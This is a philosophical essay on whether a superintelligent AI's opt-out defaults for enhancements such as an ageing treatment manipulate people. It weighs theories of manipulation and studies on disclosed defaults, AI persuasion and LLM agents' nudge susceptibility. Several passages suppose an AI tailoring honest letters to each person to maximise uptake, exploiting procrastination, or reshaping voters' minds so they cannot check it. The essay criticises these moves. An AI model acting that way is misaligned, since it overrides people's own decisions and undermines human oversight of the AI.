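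So the 8 people in the example are unlikely to be a random selection. They may have private reasons, have recently changed their minds, write very little, or belong to groups that the training data cover badly. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, of whom 21 supported the idea of predictors, but bias against minorities was one of their main worries.

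Marchegiani presents the problem of missing reasons as a dilemma. If a patient's data contain a clear statement of what the patient wanted, doctors and relatives should read the statement itself, along with its date and context. If the data contain nothing relevant, the model will still produce an answer, based on patterns from the general population, such as a correlation between ordering Chinese food, watching horror films and refusing life support. The answer may sound like the patient, which makes the guess look more personal than it is. Marchegiani would prefer a search tool that finds the patient's own words and quotes them exactly.

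The dilemma is too simple, because much evidence is neither decisive nor irrelevant. A hundred passing remarks about hospitals, independence and old age might together reveal a good deal, and a model could combine them better than a tired relative could. Earp and colleagues also reply that relatives, like models, make mistakes, and that no method can establish for certain what an unconscious patient would have said. They want researchers to build the predictor and compare it with surrogates, which seems right for patients who can't answer.

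### When the system learns from its own influence

A default affects the data used for later predictions. Suppose that 50 of every 100 people want small, reversible enhancements and 50 don't, and that the AI begins by giving everyone one. A fifth of the unwilling people opt out, so 90 people keep it. If the AI assumes that they kept it because they wanted it, it will give all 90 the next enhancement. Forty of them don't want that one either, and a fifth of those 40, or 8 people, opt out.

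The AI is right about 60 people, but judging by people's behaviour, it now looks right about 92, counting the 82 who kept the second enhancement and the 10 it left alone.

The AI could regularly ask a new random sample of people to choose without a default, like Porat and Strahilevitz's "guinea pigs", and learn only from their answers. That would remove the influence of its own defaults on the data, but the answers would still reflect older pressures. For example, most American women take their husband's surname when they marry, and hardly any men take their wife's. A default that changed every bride's name would match most brides' choices. Porat and Strahilevitz oppose it, partly because a sexist custom may have shaped what women want and the law would reinforce the custom. They are more sympathetic to a default based on many traits at once, such as education, diet and shopping habits. But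 extra traits only make the prediction more accurate, and don't make the preference any less a product of the custom.

People may also change to fit the predictions. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, an essay attacking Sunstein's proposal, describes someone who accepts a choice engine's recommendation, comes to like the result, and next time wants something closer to what the engine would pick, until the two always agree. The essay offers indirect evidence from a study in which school students who used ChatGPT scored 48 percent higher on practice work and 17 percent lower on an exam taken without it. This suggests that help can weaken a skill, but it is little evidence of how help affects what people want from life. The cognitive change would make people fit the predictions far more directly.

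### Three different things to predict

The AI also has to decide whether to predict what a person would choose now, what she would choose with better information, or what would benefit her. Suppose that Maria would refuse the ageing treatment today because she thinks that living for centuries means centuries of frailty. A default based on her current choice would be no. She would accept if she understood that her body would stay young, so a default based on her informed choice would be yes. But the AI might forecast that she would be happier with an ordinary lifespan, because most of her friends intend to refuse and she would be lonely without them. A default based on what would benefit her would then be no.

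| What the AI predicts | What it could learn from | How anyone could check |
|---|---|---|
| What Maria would pick | Her past choices and those of similar people | Ask her |
| What she would pick if informed | The choices of similar people who understand the treatment | Inform her, then ask |
| What would benefit her | The lives of people already treated | Wait, and agree on what counts as a good life |

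Predictions of what people would pick are the easiest to check, but they can reproduce people's mistakes. Fewer than one in five patients whose hearts stop in hospital survive to be discharged. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues analysed a survey of 1,469 older Swiss adults to see whether knowledge of such survival rates is related to wanting resuscitation. If false beliefs shape those wishes, a predictor trained on the answers could score very well by reproducing a misunderstanding.

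Sunstein applies more than one standard. He would enrol employees in the pension plan most likely to improve their well-being, which may not be the one they would choose. But for how much detail a choice engine should show people, he suggests following what they would want if they were informed and free from bias. Cosmos Institute objects that the engine has to decide what counts as a bias and how much information is enough, so its picture of an "informed" Maria partly reflects its own judgments. Defenders can answer that the guinea pigs are real people who choose after learning about the options. That is a good answer for the guinea pigs' own choices, but the engine still has to predict Maria's, because she isn't one of them.

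Even a correct prediction doesn't determine what to do. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates what a patient would have decided from whether doctors ought to follow that decision. Five of the 26 surrogates in the interview study would not use a predictor, because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests.

### A default that nobody else shares

When one default covers everyone, neighbours can compare their experiences and voters can demand a different rule. People in England could argue about opt-out organ donation because the same law applied to all of them. If the AI gives Maria a treatment date and her neighbour none, neither can easily tell whether the difference reflects their wishes, a mistake, or the AI's view of which of them is more useful. Porat and Strahilevitz concede a similar point about shops that charge some customers more than others. Unequal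 prices are much harder to spot when terms are personal than when everyone gets the same terms, and what is "hard to detect is more difficult to oppose".

They would let people see the profile behind their defaults, correct it, or choose the ordinary default instead. They are also open to personalising defaults only for people who ask for it. A defender could add that voters can debate a tax code that gives everyone a different bill, because its rules are public. Independent auditors could check whether the AI was treating unwilling people more often in some groups than in others.

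These safeguards may be enough for contract terms. They do less for a permanent treatment, because checking a profile takes longer than answering the question. Maria could say yes or no in a fraction of the time she would need to open the AI's file on her, find the error and correct it. A superintelligent AI's prediction may also be impossible for anyone to follow, unlike tax rules, which a taxpayer can work through with a calculator.

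### When to act on a prediction

Porat and Strahilevitz accept that some defaults may protect values so important that people should give up the protection only by explicitly waiving it. Their example is a tenant's right to a habitable home. A statistical model might predict that a thrifty tenant would give up the right for a lower rent, but society may rather have some tenants pay for protection they don't want than have others lose protection they badly need. A person's right not to have their body altered without permission is at least as good a candidate for requiring an explicit waiver. On that view, a prediction that someone would agree to the ageing treatment can't replace their agreement.

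In an emergency, when agreement is impossible, a careful prediction may still be the best available evidence, and the AI should use it alongside whatever the family knows.

The AI could also use its predictions to save people effort once it has asked them. Earp and colleagues cite Ballantyne and Style's suggestion that a predictor could fill in a patient's advance directive for the patient to approve or edit while still able to. An AI could likewise fill in the details of an enhancement, such as the dose and date, and wait for approval. It should leave the yes-or-no answer blank, because a marked answer would sway people, as it did in the trials of advance directives. For people who answer "decide for me", it could fill in everything.

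## Whether an enhancement default manipulates people

A pension default works partly because people put off filling in forms. Many philosophers think it is underhand to exploit that weakness, even for people's own good. Their complaint would also apply to an enhancement default, even if it matched most people's wishes. Whether they are right depends on what counts as manipulation and which part of a default's influence they object to.

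### Four accounts of manipulation

Most philosophers place manipulation between giving people reasons and forcing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) starts with the idea that manipulation bypasses reasoning, as a subliminal advertisement would if it worked. But "bypassing" is hard to define. If it means that the person doesn't reason at all, nagging and guilt trips aren't manipulative, but if it means any influence other than giving reasons, even dressing smartly for a job interview is manipulative.

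On a second account, manipulating people means trying to get them to make mistakes. In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Noggle held that manipulators try to make a person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them. For example, beliefs should be true, and people should attend most to what matters most. In 2025 he extended the account to pressure, arguing that nagging works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake.

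On a third account, manipulation is hidden influence. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines it as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is hidden if the people affected don't notice it and couldn't easily find out about it. By this test, nutrition labels aren't manipulative, but putting healthy food at eye level probably is. Susser and colleagues add that a large enough benefit might still justify it.

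Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, replies that some manipulation is open. In one of his examples, Janice cancels a trip to New York because her father keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She can see what he is doing, but it still works. Klenk proposes that manipulators want someone to do something and don't care whether their method shows the person any reason to do it, though they may care whether such a reason exists. He therefore counts parents and paternalistic choice architects as manipulators, without implying that they always act wrongly. He first called this carelessness, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he prefers "indifference", since a manipulator may plan with great care.

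### Which part of a default is manipulative?

A default influences people because opting out takes effort, the default looks like a recommendation, and leaving it feels like a loss. Suppose the AI writes to everyone with the date of their ageing treatment, explains why it recommends the treatment, and says they can refuse it with one word. If the advice is honest and sound, then under all four accounts of manipulation, the AI does not manipulate someone who finds the explanation convincing and keeps the appointment.

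But even honest advice has to come in some order. Lichtenberg (2016), in *For Your Own Good*, retells the lawyer William Simon's story of Mrs. Jones, a housekeeper accused of leaving the scene of a minor traffic accident. Simon gave her the advantages of a plea deal first and the drawbacks second, then said the deal wouldn't be "total justice". She was ready to refuse it. A colleague then presented the same considerations in a different order, without that remark, and she accepted. Lichtenberg concludes that, in practice, informing people can almost never be separated from nudging them. That is a good reason to check the wording of the AI's letter, but it doesn't make an honest explanation equivalent to a trick.

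Effort is more complicated because it affects people in different ways. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe would all refuse enhancement if asked, but all three receive it under the default.

- Ana never sees the letter.
- Ben reads it, means to refuse and keeps putting it off.
- Chloe reads it, objects slightly and decides that replying isn't worth the bother.

The AI hasn't manipulated Ana, because it hasn't influenced any of her decisions. It has altered her body without her permission, which is a different and probably more serious complaint. Chloe made her own decision, though a small burden swayed it.

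Ben is the one with a complaint about manipulation. The default takes effect without engaging his reasoning and against the conclusion he reached. He also fails to do what he thinks best, which is a mistake on Noggle's account. He would have procrastinated under an opt-in rule too, but then his delay would have left him untreated, as he wished. If the AI chose an opt-out rule because it expected such delays to increase the number of people enhanced, it was also indifferent in Klenk's sense. The AI might be cleared of manipulation only on the hidden-influence account, since the letter told Ben the rule.

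An enhancement default may also manipulate people by creating a sense of loss. Once the AI has assigned people a treatment date, refusing may feel like giving up centuries of life that already belong to them, although the treatment is worth the same whether they have to opt in or opt out. Few people would notice this effect, and it gives them no new reason to accept.

| Account | Honest recommendation | Putting off a refusal | Feeling that refusal is a loss |
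|---|---|---|---|
| Bypasses reasoning | No | Yes | Largely |
| Leads to a mistake | No, if the advice is sound | Yes, for people who meant to refuse | Yes, if the feeling exaggerates the loss |
| Hidden | No | Not if the letter states the rule | Usually |
| Indifferent to giving reasons | No | Yes, if the AI counts on delay | Yes, if the AI counts on the feeling |

The AI could make the same recommendation without a default by requiring people to choose. A default also relies on people putting off the decision and makes opting out feel like a loss. Most of these accounts call those two effects manipulative, rather than the recommendation itself, so a defender can't justify the default by pointing out that recommendations are harmless.

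An AI might also manipulate people without intending to. Suppose it tests two letters, and 70 percent of people keep their appointments after reading a full explanation, while 80 percent do after reading a vague one. A system built to maximise uptake would send the vague letter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses algorithms that try out designs and keep whatever changes behaviour most. Some philosophers deny that a machine without intentions can manipulate anyone. Others would call it manipulation if the designers took too little care to prevent it. The second view seems more useful here, because Ben is in the same position whether or not the AI meant to manipulate him.

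### Losing control of one's own choices

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch made one of the best-known objections to nudging in 2010. Collins quotes their comparison in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* between a driver forced by law to wear a seat belt and a person who brushes their teeth because of a subliminal message. The driver is unhappy but has still chosen to buckle up from a limited set of options, whereas the other person's choice isn't really their own. Hausman and Welch conclude that shaping people's choices for their own benefit can be "alarmingly intrusive" because it reduces their control over how they evaluate their options.

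This reverses the usual ranking, in which a nudge is always milder than a law. If a law forced people to accept the ageing treatment, they would know who had overruled them and could campaign against it, whereas Ben may blame only himself for not replying.

Thaler and Sunstein would answer that Ben was free to refuse. But Martin Wilkinson argued in a 2013 article on nudging and manipulation that a way out isn't enough to prevent manipulation. He drew on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that manipulation leaves a person's options alone but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". The victim of a confidence trick, for example, is manipulated despite being free to walk away. Wilkinson also thought that people can consent to being manipulated, for example by asking a friend to trick them into saving money. An employee who would welcome a push towards a pension may therefore have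 no complaint, but Ben never asked for a push towards the ageing treatment.

Moles (2015), in *Nudging for Liberals*, accepts that nudges are sometimes manipulative but defends them as easy to resist. On the test he adopts, people can easily resist an influence if they can become aware of it, can hold back the response it triggers, and aren't in a situation that undermines either ability. By this standard, Ben could probably have easily resisted the letter, which makes the wrong done to him smaller. But he still didn't resist it, and the AI could have predicted that many people like him wouldn't.

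Moles also answers the charge that nudging is disrespectful because it assumes that people can't run their own lives. He argues that nearly everyone procrastinates and misjudges risks, so a policy that allows for these failings doesn't rank some citizens below others. An AI that gave everyone the same default wouldn't rank them either, but it would treat its own judgement as better than everyone else's. It might be right about that. Hausman (2018) admits that a wise, well-informed older sibling who sought his good could make better decisions for him than he does. But people don't usually think that being wiser entitles a sibling to make those decisions without asking.

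### Domination by a kind master

Another objection applies however a particular default works. In the republican tradition of political thought, people are unfree if someone else has uncontrolled power over them, even if that person never uses it badly. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time. Schmidt, in *Power to Nudge*, calls such power "alien control" and sets out how critics apply the idea to nudges. Voters can see and object to taxes and bans, but nudges are easier to miss, so a government that relies on nudges may gain power that citizens can't check.

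Schmidt answers that the power to nudge isn't alien control if it is open and democratically controlled, and that governments can meet both conditions. He adds that private companies already nudge people with far less supervision. A public default may protect people from that, so reducing domination can require more public nudging. This is a good defence of a pension default that a parliament has debated and could repeal. It would also support a public rule to stop companies from enrolling their customers in enhancements.

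A public vote on enhancement defaults would protect people from a superintelligent AI only if they could really overrule it, and an AI able to persuade almost anyone could steer the vote. Cognitive enhancement creates a further problem, because the AI would be altering the minds of the voters who were supposed to control it. Even if every change were an improvement, an electorate that the AI had redesigned would be a poor check on it. A treatment for ageing would raise this problem far less.

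### Do defaults give people reasons?

Thaler and Sunstein's point that no way of arranging choices is neutral doesn't settle whether a default manipulates people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jones, who can't avoid bumping into other passengers on a crowded subway car but still isn't entitled to bump someone competing with him for a job out of the door just before it closes.

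In 2016, Sunstein defined an action as manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage or appeal to a person's capacity for reflection. By that definition, manipulation is a matter of degree, and a default that people are clearly told about and can easily refuse is mildly manipulative at worst. In his 2025 book on manipulation, he proposes a legal right against it and applies that right to artificial intelligence, nudges and sludge, among other things. He doubts that anyone can define manipulation precisely, but thinks the law needs only a definition that identifies the practices worth regulating. He has also argued that a manipulative nudge can sometimes be justified.

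The word "sufficiently" matters most in this definition. A few seconds' thought is enough for a printer setting, and perhaps a few minutes' for a pension that an employee can leave. It would be strange to apply the same standard to a permanent change in how someone thinks. If a default raises uptake of such a change mainly among people who haven't thought about it, it doesn't sufficiently engage their capacity for reflection, even if they could easily have refused.

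The philosopher Neil Levy goes further and denies that nudges bypass reasoning at all. In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, he argues that a well-designed nudge presents reasons to mental processes whose function is to respond to such reasons. A post on Oxford's Uehiro Centre blog applies the argument to defaults. An option is usually the default because most people find it good enough or because experts chose it, so it makes sense to accept it. The mental processes that respond to nudges sometimes go wrong, as does conscious deliberation.

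Levy is right about many people who accept defaults, but his argument depends on why an option is the default, even when a superintelligent AI has set it. When a treatment is new, most people can't yet have found it good enough, so all anyone can learn from the default is that the AI chose it. The AI's choice is evidence for the treatment only if people have grounds to trust the AI's aims as well as its intelligence. A default also gives a reason only to someone who notices it. Ana received no reason, and Ben had already weighed the AI's recommendation and decided against it.

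### When neither answer is better

People usually justify a paternalistic nudge by saying that it corrects an error, as when automatic enrolment gives procrastinators the pension they wanted. Hausman points out in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* that calling a choice an error requires some standard of correctness. Thaler and Sunstein's standard is what people would prefer without their biases. Hausman objects that behavioural economists themselves have found that people lack a stable ranking of their options, so removing the biases may not reveal any underlying preferences.

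Raskoff (2022), in *Nudges and hard choices*, develops this problem for medicine. She calls a choice hard when a person prefers each option in some ways but has no overall preference. This differs from finding the options equally good. If someone torn between becoming a doctor and becoming a philosopher found the two careers exactly equal, a 1 percent rise in doctors' pay would settle the matter. Often it doesn't, because she hasn't decided how much money matters to her compared with freedom.

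Raskoff argues that people resolve such choices by deciding what to care about more, and so partly what kind of person to be. She calls this "formative autonomy". Suppose a student has not yet formed a preference between medicine and philosophy. Her adviser enrols her in medical courses and tells her that she can cancel if she prefers philosophy. She may drift into medicine without ever deciding, and later come to like it. The adviser has taken away her chance to form a preference for herself, even though he hasn't overridden one.

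The ageing treatment could easily present a hard choice, for example to a woman of seventy whose husband has refused it. She wants centuries of health but also wants to grow old with him. Adding ten more years of life or making the treatment slightly easier wouldn't settle the question. Neither answer is a mistake by her own values, so a default can't correct a mistake and can only settle the matter before she does.

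Her case also undermines a common defence of defaults, that they influence only people who don't feel strongly. One group of bioethicists drew that conclusion from the first advance-directive trial, because no patient changed their choice after learning of the experiment. Raskoff thinks that people facing a hard choice are instead especially easy to sway, because they have no settled preference, and that when such a choice is also important, it matters most that they settle it themselves.

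A defender of the default could object that people drift under an opt-in rule too. The woman who never makes up her mind will grow old and die, and she won't have chosen that either. This objection is serious, and Raskoff doesn't claim that formative autonomy always comes first. She also recommends nudges that encourage people to stop and think. Here, the AI could ask the woman what she wants from the next twenty years and help her talk it over with her husband. Opt-in leaves her able to decide until she is close to death, but the default would also leave her able to decide if she could stop the treatment whenever she liked, and it would give her more time.

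Raskoff's argument doesn't apply to the many people who would want the treatment without hesitation, or to choices too trivial for drifting to matter, such as what to have for breakfast. The cognitive change seems likely to produce more hard choices than the ageing treatment, because people would be choosing what sort of mind to have. A poet might value both her restlessness and the calm that would replace it, and learning more about the treatment wouldn't settle which she should value more.

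### Steering a choice and altering a brain

Besides steering people into treatment, the AI would affect their minds afterwards through the cognitive change itself. Philosophers disagree about whether that is worse than steering people from outside. In 2007 Levy proposed an "ethical parity principle". In its weaker form, any good reason for objecting to a change in people's surroundings must count equally against a similar change inside their heads. On this view, altering a brain is not especially wrong in itself.

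John Danaher rejected the principle in 2019, but he finds outside influences more troubling than changes inside the brain. Galletti explains Danaher's argument, which concerns enhancements meant to make people behave better, in *Internal and external moral enhancements* (2023). Danaher compares drugs and other changes to the brain with devices such as an app that prompts people to give to charity or a bracelet that shocks them when they misbehave. He argues that a change inside the brain becomes part of a person's conscious life, whereas a device can easily bypass their moral reasoning and make them passive recipients. He also thinks a legitimate government must act in ways that citizens can understand and take part in, and that outside steering makes this harder.

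Galletti agrees that the effect on people's ability to reflect is what matters, but doubts that either kind of enhancement is better in general. That doubt seems right, because a drug that made someone placid could weaken reflection more than a bracelet would.

An enhancement default would combine the two methods by steering people from outside to change them inside. Even if Danaher is right that changing the brain is the better method, his argument can't justify the default, because the default is the sort of outside influence he objects to. Levy's principle is awkward for defenders of nudging, because if a default respects people by feeding useful information to their automatic mental processes, a brain implant that did the same without permission would seem to respect them too. Anyone who finds the implant unacceptable needs to explain why the default is different, or accept that giving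 reasons in Levy's sense isn't enough to respect people.

In *Neural Implants and the TRICK to Autonomy*, Kiener and Douglas assess brain implants using three tests from the debate about nudges: whether the influence is transparent, whether it leaves the person rational, and whether the person can resist it. All three are imperfect guides. For example, a patient with epilepsy might sensibly choose an implant that prevents seizures without warning her, because the warnings make her anxious.

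In a more worrying case, Robert, an imagined patient with bipolar disorder, has an implant that steadies his emotions. He considers a stressful job far from his family and his therapist. Whenever he starts to feel anxious about it, the implant calms him, so he takes the job and becomes ill. The cognitive change could affect later decisions about enhancement in a similar way. If it made people calmer, they might feel less alarm at a second treatment and be less likely to refuse it. They could still refuse with one word, but the AI would have weakened the feelings that lead people to refuse.

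Kiener and Douglas add a fourth test, which concerns the implant's effect on consent. Their example is Victor, a pianist whose implant controls his bipolar disorder but takes away his love of music. When it begins to make his fingers clumsy, doctors offer him alternatives that would preserve his ability to play. He no longer cares about playing, so he keeps the implant. He understands his situation and nobody is pressuring him, but his continued consent results partly from the implant. Kiener and Douglas think the doctors shouldn't simply accept that consent. They could pause or weaken the implant while he decides, or ask patients beforehand how to treat their later decisions.

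Victor and Robert both agreed to their implants. People who received the cognitive change by default might not have agreed to anything, and the AI couldn't pause a permanent change while they reconsidered.

### A verdict on each treatment

The most plausible view of manipulation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that it is usually wrong to some degree, but a great enough good can outweigh the wrong. Even then, it is better to achieve the same good without manipulation if possible. In the entry's example, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend may be justified in manipulating her into staying away, but ought to try an honest conversation first.

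On this view, a default for the ageing treatment would be only mildly manipulative if the AI explained it honestly and made refusal easy. It would still wrong people who meant to refuse and some who were undecided, though not those who accepted the AI's advice. The possible benefit is enormous and might outweigh that wrong if there were no other way to reach people in time, but the AI can usually make the same recommendation and wait for an answer. The default is easiest to defend for undecided people who are likely to die before they make up their minds, provided that they could stop the treatment later.

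Making the cognitive change the default would be seriously manipulative. The AI would be using people's procrastination to gain permanent influence over how they think, including how they judge its next proposal. Most people would lose little if the AI waited for their answer, so the default has no comparable benefit to weigh against this wrong.

Some people would have a complaint even if the default manipulated nobody. The philosopher Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. If she is correct, Ben's complaint is the same as Ana's, which is that the AI changed them without their permission.

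## Whether openness can justify steering by a far more intelligent planner

An AI accused of manipulating people could answer that it hides nothing, since it publishes its rules, tells everyone about the default and explains why it chose one. That answer would largely clear a pension office of the charge, but it may do little to clear a planner that can predict how each person will react to whatever it says.

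### What a planner can be open about

A planner can announce a policy in general terms, as a government does when it says that it uses defaults. It can go further and tell people, when they choose, that a default applies to them and what effect it expects the default to have. For example, it could tell them that more people will receive the ageing treatment because silence counts as acceptance.

The philosopher Luc Bovens argued in 2009 that an attentive person should be able to detect each nudge. He thought a general announcement that nudges were in use wasn't enough, because a government could admit to hiding subliminal images in television programmes and viewers still couldn't spot one. But he didn't ask planners to point out every nudge, because he thought that nudges "typically work best in the dark". A 2011 House of Lords report settled for much the same standard, partly because fuller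 disclosure might make nudges less effective.

Thaler and Sunstein use a different test, the publicity principle, which they take from the philosopher John Rawls. It forbids a government to adopt any policy that it could not or would not defend publicly to its citizens. A planner could pass this test without telling people anything when they choose.

An enhancement default announced by letter would meet Bovens's requirement. It would probably satisfy the publicity principle too, but only because that principle was designed for human officials, who find some policies embarrassing or impossible to defend. A superintelligent AI could presumably make a good public case for almost any policy, so its ability to defend one would be little evidence that the policy was right.

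### Experiments with disclosed defaults

If defaults worked only when people were unaware of them, disclosing them would be an excellent safeguard. In *Warning* (2015), Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues tested this with hypothetical advance directives. Their participants, mostly well-educated Americans, received forms with answers already ticked in favour of either comfort or longer life. Some learned about the experiment beforehand and others only afterwards.

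Among people who didn't yet know about the default, 46.9 percent of answers about five specific treatments, such as feeding tubes, favoured comfort when comfort was the default, compared with 30.2 percent when longer life was. This gap was 17 percentage points, compared with 10 among people who had been warned. People who learned about the default afterwards then filled in a blank form, and their answers still differed by 11 points depending on which default they had first seen. The default didn't affect answers to the broader question of whether to aim for comfort or longer life, on which most people already had a firm view.

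The warning also told participants that others had the opposite answers pre-ticked, so they had little reason to read the ticks as advice. An AI that disclosed its default, by contrast, would probably recommend the treatment in the same letter.

*Ethically Deployed Defaults* (Steffel, Williams and Pogacar, 2016) compared how defaults worked with and without telling people their intended effect. One experiment offered free hot chocolate at a university. Without disclosure, everyone took whipped cream when it was the default, compared with 6 percent when it wasn't. With a sign explaining the default and its purpose, the figures were 90 and 2 percent. In another experiment, 779 adults imagined choosing extra amenities for a flat. They chose an average of 8.8 when the landlord included the extras by default and 4.5 when tenants had to add them. Disclosure did not detectably change that gap.

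In a further experiment, participants rated the landlord as more ethical, and were more willing to deal with him again, if he explained the default before they chose instead of afterwards. His openness did not weaken the default. In later experiments, the same team weakened defaults by encouraging people to put into words why they preferred one option or the other.

Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues found in a laboratory experiment that a default for contributions to climate protection could be open and still work, though they called part of the evidence inconclusive. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 23 publications, most of them about defaults, with 15,855 participants in total. Open nudges changed behaviour slightly more than covert ones, by 0.12 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). Corrections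 for publication bias gave estimates from −0.09 to 0.40, and the advantage disappeared in the studies that also had a group without any nudge. So openness probably doesn't weaken defaults much, but there is no good evidence that it generally strengthens them.

Many participants may have missed the disclosure. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, notes that in several studies only about half the participants, or fewer, could correctly answer a simple question about it. In two other studies, about a third of people noticed an undisclosed default and almost 60 percent noticed a disclosed one. Contrary to the usual result, disclosure in one study reduced the share of people giving part of a 50-cent bonus to charity from 62 to 50 percent.

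These experiments show that an influence can still affect people who have been told about it. We can't infer from them how strongly a disclosed enhancement default would steer people, because nearly all the choices were imaginary or trivial, and people would surely read a letter about their own ageing more carefully than a sign about cream.

### A planner that can predict each answer

Suppose the AI has two letters about the ageing treatment. Both give the date, say that silence counts as acceptance and explain how to refuse. One adds that treated people would live another 1,400 years on average. The other adds that half of them would be dead within about a thousand years. Both statements are true, and both follow from the same yearly risk of death. To use invented numbers, 100 people might respond like this:

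| Number of people | If they get the "1,400 years" letter | If they get the "half dead" letter |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | Accept | Accept |
| 15 | Accept | Refuse |
| 10 | Refuse | Accept |
| 30 | Refuse | Refuse |

An AI that sends everyone the same letter can get either 60 acceptances or 55. If it can predict how each person would respond to each letter and choose which one to send them, it can get any number from 45 to 70. For the 25 people in the middle two rows, the AI determines the answer by choosing the letter. If it had thousands of accurate letters to choose from, that group would probably be much larger.

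The AI can predict how people will react to any disclosure it makes about its steering. Suppose it were asked to add the sentence "We chose this wording because we expected you to accept." That would put some people off, while others would find the candour reassuring, as the landlord's tenants did. The AI can choose the wording and placing of the disclosure with those reactions in mind, which makes the disclosure part of the design too.

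Experiments on people suggest that disclosing a nudge can itself influence behaviour. Michaelsen says a disclosure may be a "double nudge", and cites a study in which the disclosure message alone influenced behaviour at least as much as the default did. *Transparent by choice* reports that disclosing a digital default in advance can increase compliance with it.

Determined contrarians are an exception. The AI could never truthfully tell them what they were about to do, because they would then do the opposite. A rule requiring the AI to tell people its predictions would therefore protect contrarians, but hardly anyone else.

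People also couldn't check the AI's reasons. An employee who distrusts a pension default can ask a financial adviser, who knows about as much as the employer does. The AI might have preferred one letter over another because of forecasts about millions of lives that no human adviser could check. It could give a simpler reason that was true but wasn't why it chose that letter.

Predicting someone's answer does not in itself wrong them. A wife may know that her husband will order the fish. But it is objectionable for a planner to choose among equally honest letters according to the answer each will produce, when the person would have decided differently after reading another. This objection does not apply to anyone who would accept after reading any honest letter, since the AI's choice of letter did not affect their answer.

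### Don't experts do this already?

Defenders can say that this kind of steering isn't new. Charities test which appeals bring in the most money, and doctors know that survival rates sound better than death rates. Both also understand things their audiences can't check.

Human experts also predict how people will respond to them, but they mostly predict averages. A charity may learn that one letter raises its donation rate by two percentage points without knowing which donors the letter swayed. Experts also have rivals of roughly equal ability, so a patient can get a second opinion and a voter can listen to the other party. An AI far more capable than everyone else would have no such rival. The comparison may also be a reason to criticize some human persuasion rather than excuse the AI's. A company that tailored honest messages to each customer's predicted weaknesses would deserve criticism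 too, even if it succeeded less often than the AI.

A better reply is that an AI with good aims would use its power well. If it steered the 25 persuadable people towards what was best for them, why should they object? Had the letter been worded differently, some of them would have died of old age. And since the AI has to send some letter, it can't avoid affecting them.

But the AI can avoid choosing the letter for its effect on uptake. It could ask people a few factual questions after they read each draft, and use the draft that left them best informed. Its choice then wouldn't depend on what it wants people to decide. If several drafts informed people equally well, it could pick one at random. An AI with good aims would presumably care whether people made up their own minds, and would welcome this rule. If the AI insisted on choosing by uptake, people would have some reason to doubt its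 aims.

The reply is strongest for someone near death, because a wrong refusal would be final. Even then, the AI could say plainly that it thinks refusing is a mistake, without searching for the one honest sentence that will change the person's mind.

### How persuasive AI already is

In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues had Americans debate either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4 online. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81 percent higher than in debates between two people. Without those facts, GPT-4's advantage was not statistically significant.

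A much larger study suggests that tailoring matters less. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models in political conversations with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Giving the model information about the person added less than one percentage point to its persuasive effect on average. Training a model to be persuasive raised its effect by up to 51 percent, and instructions on how to argue raised it by up to 27 percent. These methods worked largely by getting the models to make more factual claims, but they also made the claims less accurate.

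An AI confined to the truth would lose some of its power to persuade. In January 2026 Thomas Costello and colleagues reported that GPT-4o could talk people into conspiracy theories about as well as out of them, but did much worse at promoting them when told to use only accurate information. This is encouraging for questions where one side is wrong, but less so for a question like whether to live for centuries, because an AI could argue well for either answer without saying anything false.

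Telling people that an AI wrote a message seems to make little difference to how much it persuades them. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policy, which moved their views by almost 10 points on a 100-point scale on average. Labelling the messages as AI-written had no detectable effect on how persuasive they were, although more than 90 percent of people believed the labels. But the labels didn't tell people what the author was trying to achieve, so we don't know from this study whether a fuller disclosure would have done more.

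Most of these experiments measured people's political opinions soon after they had read or talked about the issues. Agreeing to a permanent treatment is a much bigger decision. On the other hand, the models were far from superintelligent.

### Could a personal AI agent protect people?

People could use their own AI to deal with the planner. It would read the planner's letters, ignore the tricks and answer as its owner would want. Current AI agents would be poor at this, because defaults seem to sway them even more than they sway people.

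Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, had language models play a game that people had played earlier, in which players choose among baskets of prizes. People chose a particular basket 51 percent of the time without a nudge and 88 percent of the time when it was the default. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku took the default almost every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did not differ significantly from people.

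Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same weakness. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) had six recent models make 21,600 choices in a simulated online grocery. Without a nudge, the agents picked the target product about half the time, by design. When the shop had already selected it, they kept it 92 percent of the time with step-by-step reasoning switched off and 86 percent with it set to high. A notice that other shoppers preferred the product had a stronger effect, and more reasoning slightly increased the share of agents' choices that followed it, from 96 to 98 percent.

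| | Reasoning off | Reasoning high |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | About 50% | About 50% |
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Notice that other shoppers preferred it | 96% | 98% |

With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash was a hopeful exception to the averages. It kept the default only 48 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent without reasoning, so the default had almost no effect on its choices. The agents were also buying groceries, where the choice of product often doesn't matter. An agent with firm instructions to refuse a treatment would have an easier time rejecting the default.

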